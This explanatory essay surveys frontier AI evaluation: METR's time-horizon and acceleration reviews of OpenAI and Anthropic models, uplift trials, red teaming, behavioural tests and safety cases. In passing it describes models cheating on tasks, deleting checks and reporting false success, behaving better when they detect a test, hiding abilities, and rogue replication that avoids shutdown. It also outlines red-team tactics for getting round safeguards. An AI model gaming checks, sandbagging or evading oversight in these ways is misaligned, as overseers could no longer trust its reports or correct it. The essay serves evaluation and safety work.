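Evaluators who want to show that a model is dangerous need evidence closer to the harm itself, such as novices who succeed at a safe but similar task with the model's help and fail without it. Collecting that evidence takes far longer than running a question test, so companies often have to choose safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

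### A low-risk finding from a time horizon

Measuring tasks by how long they take people seemed to offer a way to keep ruling out danger as models improved. METR relied on this measure in late 2025 when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers: AI making AI researchers more than ten times faster, and "rogue replication", in which a system acquires the resources it needs to run without people and avoids being shut down.

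METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people that long. The 95% interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Since a company can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it, METR also projected the time horizon of models OpenAI might build over the next six months. It combined many plausible growth rates and starting horizons, and allowed for OpenAI having had similar models internally before the release. From near the top of the resulting range, it took a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

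Agents with horizons under 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR argued that such agents could not speed up research tenfold, because people would have to check their work. In at least some areas, checking and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it. An engineer who needs ten hours to write a program and an hour and a half to check one would be only 6.7 times as fast, even if the AI wrote the code instantly.

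The gap between tests and real work supported the safety conclusion here. METR had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems and then make catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine, so it treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in practice. It also checked whether its own choices had hidden a much higher horizon. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, but neither result changed the conclusion.

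The finding relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that METR had received any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published text.

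The 20-hour ceiling was a weaker part of the argument, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure a horizon that long. To see how long a horizon the tasks could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considered even these figures biased upward.

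Models soon reached that range. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI's models in April, although the two figures come from different task sets. When Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in May, The Decoder reported that METR could still use its tasks to distinguish a much more capable model from the known ones, but could not measure precisely enough to extrapolate. METR had relied on such extrapolation for its low-risk finding. That finding may still have been right, since it covered only OpenAI's models over six months, but METR could not repeat the argument for stronger models with the same tasks.

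### From entry-level researchers to the pace of progress

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not do everything an entry-level researcher does. But it warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report included a staff survey on model use, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

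METR also objects to the human comparison itself, because AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automates the work. Suppose a model does 80% of a junior researcher's tasks almost instantly and none of the rest. It can't replace the researcher, but the researcher could do the work up to five times as fast. A test that measures only whether the model can replace the researcher would miss this speedup.

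Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its policy. Under version 3 and its updates, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The policy compares that pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect without that help. AI automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. This is in effect a human baseline for a whole organisation, because the reference is what people achieved when they did nearly all the research themselves.

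Such a baseline avoids the problem of saturated tests, but it is hard to estimate. For example, if a company's index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

Doubling progress is also very different from doubling what each researcher gets done, a distinction Anthropic clarified in April. Cotra estimates that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. A model's capability depends on computing power as well as better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with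 the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because each new discovery is harder than the last. The estimate depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times as much labour.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

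Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to mid-July. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but was less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated. The public version of the report put the acceleration from automated research at less than a factor of 2.

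METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just under 2, and that Anthropic said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It thought "about 2" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than 2", which a reader could have taken to mean 1.3.

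METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The risk could be low even if the threshold had been crossed, because it is meant as an early warning that Anthropic could reach while its models were still far from able to cause a catastrophe.

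METR published a broader assessment of the acceleration on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, with about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

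The public figures alone therefore can't show whether the pace of progress has doubled, because they fit both a doubling and a much smaller speed-up measured against a slow earlier period. METR's conclusion also rested on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

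Anthropic's own position changed within days. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's is about a single model and the second amendment's is about the direction of the company's research.

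This is a rare case of a company deciding that a threshold applies, and it did so without any model matching an expert on a test. Acting on expectations has a clear advantage, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic has not stated which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. When it announced the decision, it was still "evaluating the implications". Its plans at this threshold include recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, both human and AI. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but has not committed to adopting them on its own.

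### How much can outsiders check?

METR's three reviews rested on very different access.

| Review | What METR examined | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | The model itself, plus OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and did neither |
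| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out the terms in the middle row. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for the acceleration assessment, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

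METR reports that Anthropic wanted the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about competitors is real, since information that speeds up rivals could add to the danger. But anyone can criticize a human baseline in a published benchmark, whereas here the public can judge only whether to trust METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report, which would give it more readers without making it public.

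In the European Union, a regulator already receives some of this material. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary and covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Their evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, which includes being valid both within the test and outside it. The code suggests methods such as question sets, task-based tests and studies of human uplift.

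These requirements do not specify which experts a developer should test or how many. If a developer cleared a model because it scored below three of the world's best virologists, a regulator could still object that the result reveals little about whether the model could help a novice. But the regulator would first need to know who the three were and how the developer chose them.

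## What do other methods of evaluation show that human comparisons do not?

Comparing a model with virologists shows how much it can do by itself. A regulator worried about novices also needs separate methods to test what a novice can do with the model's help, whether the model's safeguards would stop that help, and what the model does when nobody is directing it.

| Method | Question answered | Human data needed | Cost | Main blind spot |
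|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | What can the model do alone, relative to people? | Scores, times or judgments from a stated group | Moderate to very high, depending on expertise and task length | What people achieve with the model |
| Uplift trial | What do people achieve with the model? | People working with and without it | About $10,000 for short coding tasks, far more for months of work | Newer models and more skilled users |
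| Ranking of models | Which model is stronger? | None | Low, because it reuses existing scores | What a lead is worth in practice |
| Adversarial testing | What misuse can a determined user obtain? | Skilled attackers, but no baseline | High | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| Behavioural test | What does the model tend to do? | Usually none | Low for simple tests, high for realistic simulations | Models that notice the test |
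| Safety case | Is this use acceptable, given all the evidence? | Whatever the evidence requires | High | Mistaken assumptions behind several pieces of evidence |

The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* roughly estimates a cost of $10,000 for 50 tasks that each take an engineer with AI about an hour. It suggests that trials with experts could cost ten times as much.

Rankings are the cheapest method of evaluation and the easiest to read too much into. For example, even the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short of the employee standard in Hong's trial.

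### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance. A large difference in results is then probably due to the AI.

Most of these trials are small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each group, would reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to about 76%, but would usually miss a rise to 60%.

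### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial in software, whose result almost nobody expected. The 16 participants were programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had five years' experience with their project. Each listed needed repairs and improvements and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in total.

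The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the AI's unreliability. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour is based on a comparison with newcomers to a project. The project's own maintainer may save no time from help that would save a newcomer an hour.

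The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, and the models are long out of date. The mistaken beliefs matter more now, because many claims about AI's benefits rest on what users report. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

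### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on working time.

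METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks by hand, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, which reduces the total by 30%, from 20 hours to 14. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work by hand. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how long each task took.

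In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR still takes the new data to suggest that recent models speed programmers up meaningfully. That is plausible, but the case depends as much on interviews and the likely direction of the bias as on the measured times.

The same reluctance could distort human baselines. *Cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers who have come to rely on AI are slower without it than engineers were before language models. If a task that took eight hours in 2024 takes today's engineers 20 hours without AI, a model that completes it will appear to have a longer time horizon, even though the model has not improved. The post doesn't measure the size of this effect.

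AI also changes which tasks people choose. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an engineer at the online shop makes eight one-hour repairs a day. AI does not speed up repairs, but it lets her produce in one hour a sales report that would take five by hand, so she switches to four repairs and four reports a day. Her uplift on the old tasks is zero. This new mix of tasks would take 24 hours by hand, so she does it three times as fast with AI. If a report is worth one and a half repairs, the value of her day's work rises by only 25%. All three figures are correct, but a company that wants to know what the AI is worth needs the last one.

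### Failing alone and still helping

Giving everyone the same task stops participants from choosing convenient ones. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

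*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test in which models, working without a person, had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Fable 5 achieved 2% of the human method's gain. However, it nearly doubled the speed of people doing a different piece of research work, so an evaluator who looked only at the test result might underestimate the model's importance to AI research.

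The two tasks are very different, though. Making a program faster gives a clear measurement after every attempt, and models are good at such work. The pilot also had no group without AI, so 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another, and the uplift from Fable 5 over no AI could be much larger. The 1.8 is also a different quantity from METR's similar figure for Anthropic's overall progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain that acceleration.

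### Losing a stronger model for 19 days

A natural experiment found almost no benefit from Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off all access to the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, and access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

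The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The programmers did not slow down without Fable 5 either. They proposed 4.8 changes per day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

This outcome had little room to improve, because 93% of the group's changes were already being merged within a week before the release. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved 95% of the changes themselves. A better model might have let them attempt harder changes or write cleaner code, but neither would show up in these figures. Hua's result therefore does not contradict METR's pilot, which used an older model for comparison and measured the quality of the work. It shows that an 11-point lead on a benchmark does not necessarily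 change how much ordinary work people finish.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of uplift in laboratory biology found that models that did very well on tests gave people little help, the opposite of Fable 5's pattern. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five practical tasks that together modelled skills needed to work with viruses. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

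Only 4 of the 77 novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The models included OpenAI's o3, which outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but access to it did not make the novices competent in the laboratory.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help is therefore more likely than none, and a very large effect is unlikely for these models and users.

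Part of the gap probably arises because the novices asking the questions, unlike the experts who write virology tests, may not recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, because later models are stronger and people are getting better at using them. Uplift trials are also hard to keep current. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during this one, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

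### What can a determined user obtain?

The models in the biology trial had their safety classifiers removed, so the trial could not show whether those classifiers would have stopped anyone. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, skilled people test such safeguards by trying to make a system do something it should refuse. They might disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not find a weakness in the time they had. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, lists other problems. People with the right expertise are hard to find, the work is expensive and can harm testers' wellbeing, and there is no common standard for comparing results. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can also remove protections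 that had withstood every attack.

Adversarial testing can show that a model will give a forbidden answer, but this does not prove that the answer would help anyone cause harm. Uplift trials measure that help, so developers need both methods. A gap in the safeguards matters less if the model gives novices no meaningful help even without them. If the model helps a great deal, a developer needs to know how long a determined person would take to bypass the safeguards.

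### What does a model tend to do?

Human comparisons measure what a model can do when it tries. A model that can repair the online shop's payment program can also delete the check that exposes the fault and report success. A high score on a programming benchmark does not show which it will do when the repair is difficult. Behavioural tests, also called propensity evaluations, put a model in situations like this and record how often it misbehaves. METR treats this question separately from ability. Its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's effect on AI research but does not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

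Rare behaviour is hard to catch. If a model deletes the check once in 10,000 repairs, a test with 1,000 repairs has a 90% chance of missing it, but a million repairs in ordinary use would include about a hundred cases.

A bigger problem, according to METR's *Progress Report*, is that models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do. METR suggests building highly realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether this is feasible. It is also exploring ways to tell from a model's internal activity or written reasoning whether the model has identified a task as a likely test. Companies could also track and investigate bad behaviour in real use, which avoids the artificial setting but finds problems only after they occur.

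Human comparisons also depend on behaviour. A capable model might hide a dangerous ability, so evaluators need some behavioural evidence before they can rely on a low score.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular use is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to repair its payment program overnight. The shop might argue that the agent rarely introduces a serious fault, that an engineer will catch most of the faults it does introduce, and that a customer cannot trick it through a message in an order form. A benchmark supports the first step, a trial with engineers the second, and adversarial testing the third. The shop must also show that the agent stays within its permissions, which requires behavioural tests.

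Combining the steps reveals assumptions that are easy to miss when each step is tested separately. If the agent introduces a serious fault in 10% of repairs and the engineer misses 10% of faults, about 1% of repairs will put a serious fault into use. That calculation assumes the engineer is as good at spotting the agent's faults as any others. If the agent's worst faults are also the hardest to notice, the rate could be close to 10%.

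METR's low-risk finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similarly relied on a time horizon and OpenAI's assurances. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own. With more kinds of evidence, one faulty test is less likely to decide the result, but most of this evidence came from Anthropic, so an error in the company's account could affect several parts of the assessment at once.

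A good argument that a model is safe can become outdated. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that evaluations alone cannot establish safety and need support from incident reporting and monitoring after release. People it interviewed also said that evaluations do not always change what companies release.

### Should risk assessment start with a human comparison?

Critics of human comparison argue that it measures the wrong thing, because harm depends on what people do with a model. A model far below expert level could supply the one step that a malicious person cannot manage, while a model above expert level might add little to what a search engine offers. The biology trial supports the second point. Paskov and colleagues add that question-and-answer benchmarks often leave out how users and models interact, so they predict real effects poorly.

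Defenders of human comparisons reply that risk assessment needs some human reference to make scores meaningful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives this as the reason for inventing the time horizon, and argues that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. Human comparisons are also faster once researchers have a baseline, since they can test a new model against it within days or weeks, while an eight-week trial may finish after the next model is out. Uplift trials also use a human baseline, the group working without AI.

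The critics are right about misuse by people. For that risk, developers should use a comparison with experts only as an early screen to decide when to pay for an uplift trial. The defenders have the better case when the worry is an AI system acting without people, such as one that copies itself to other computers or carries out research alone. There is no user whose uplift evaluators could measure, so they have to find out which tasks the system can complete by itself, and then use behavioural tests to find out whether it would do them.

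A hospital that wants its doctors to use a model should compare how they perform with and without it, because even if the model outperforms doctors working alone, its output may still mislead them or add nothing to what they know. If the hospital wants the model to read scans without a doctor, it should compare the model's readings with those of doctors.
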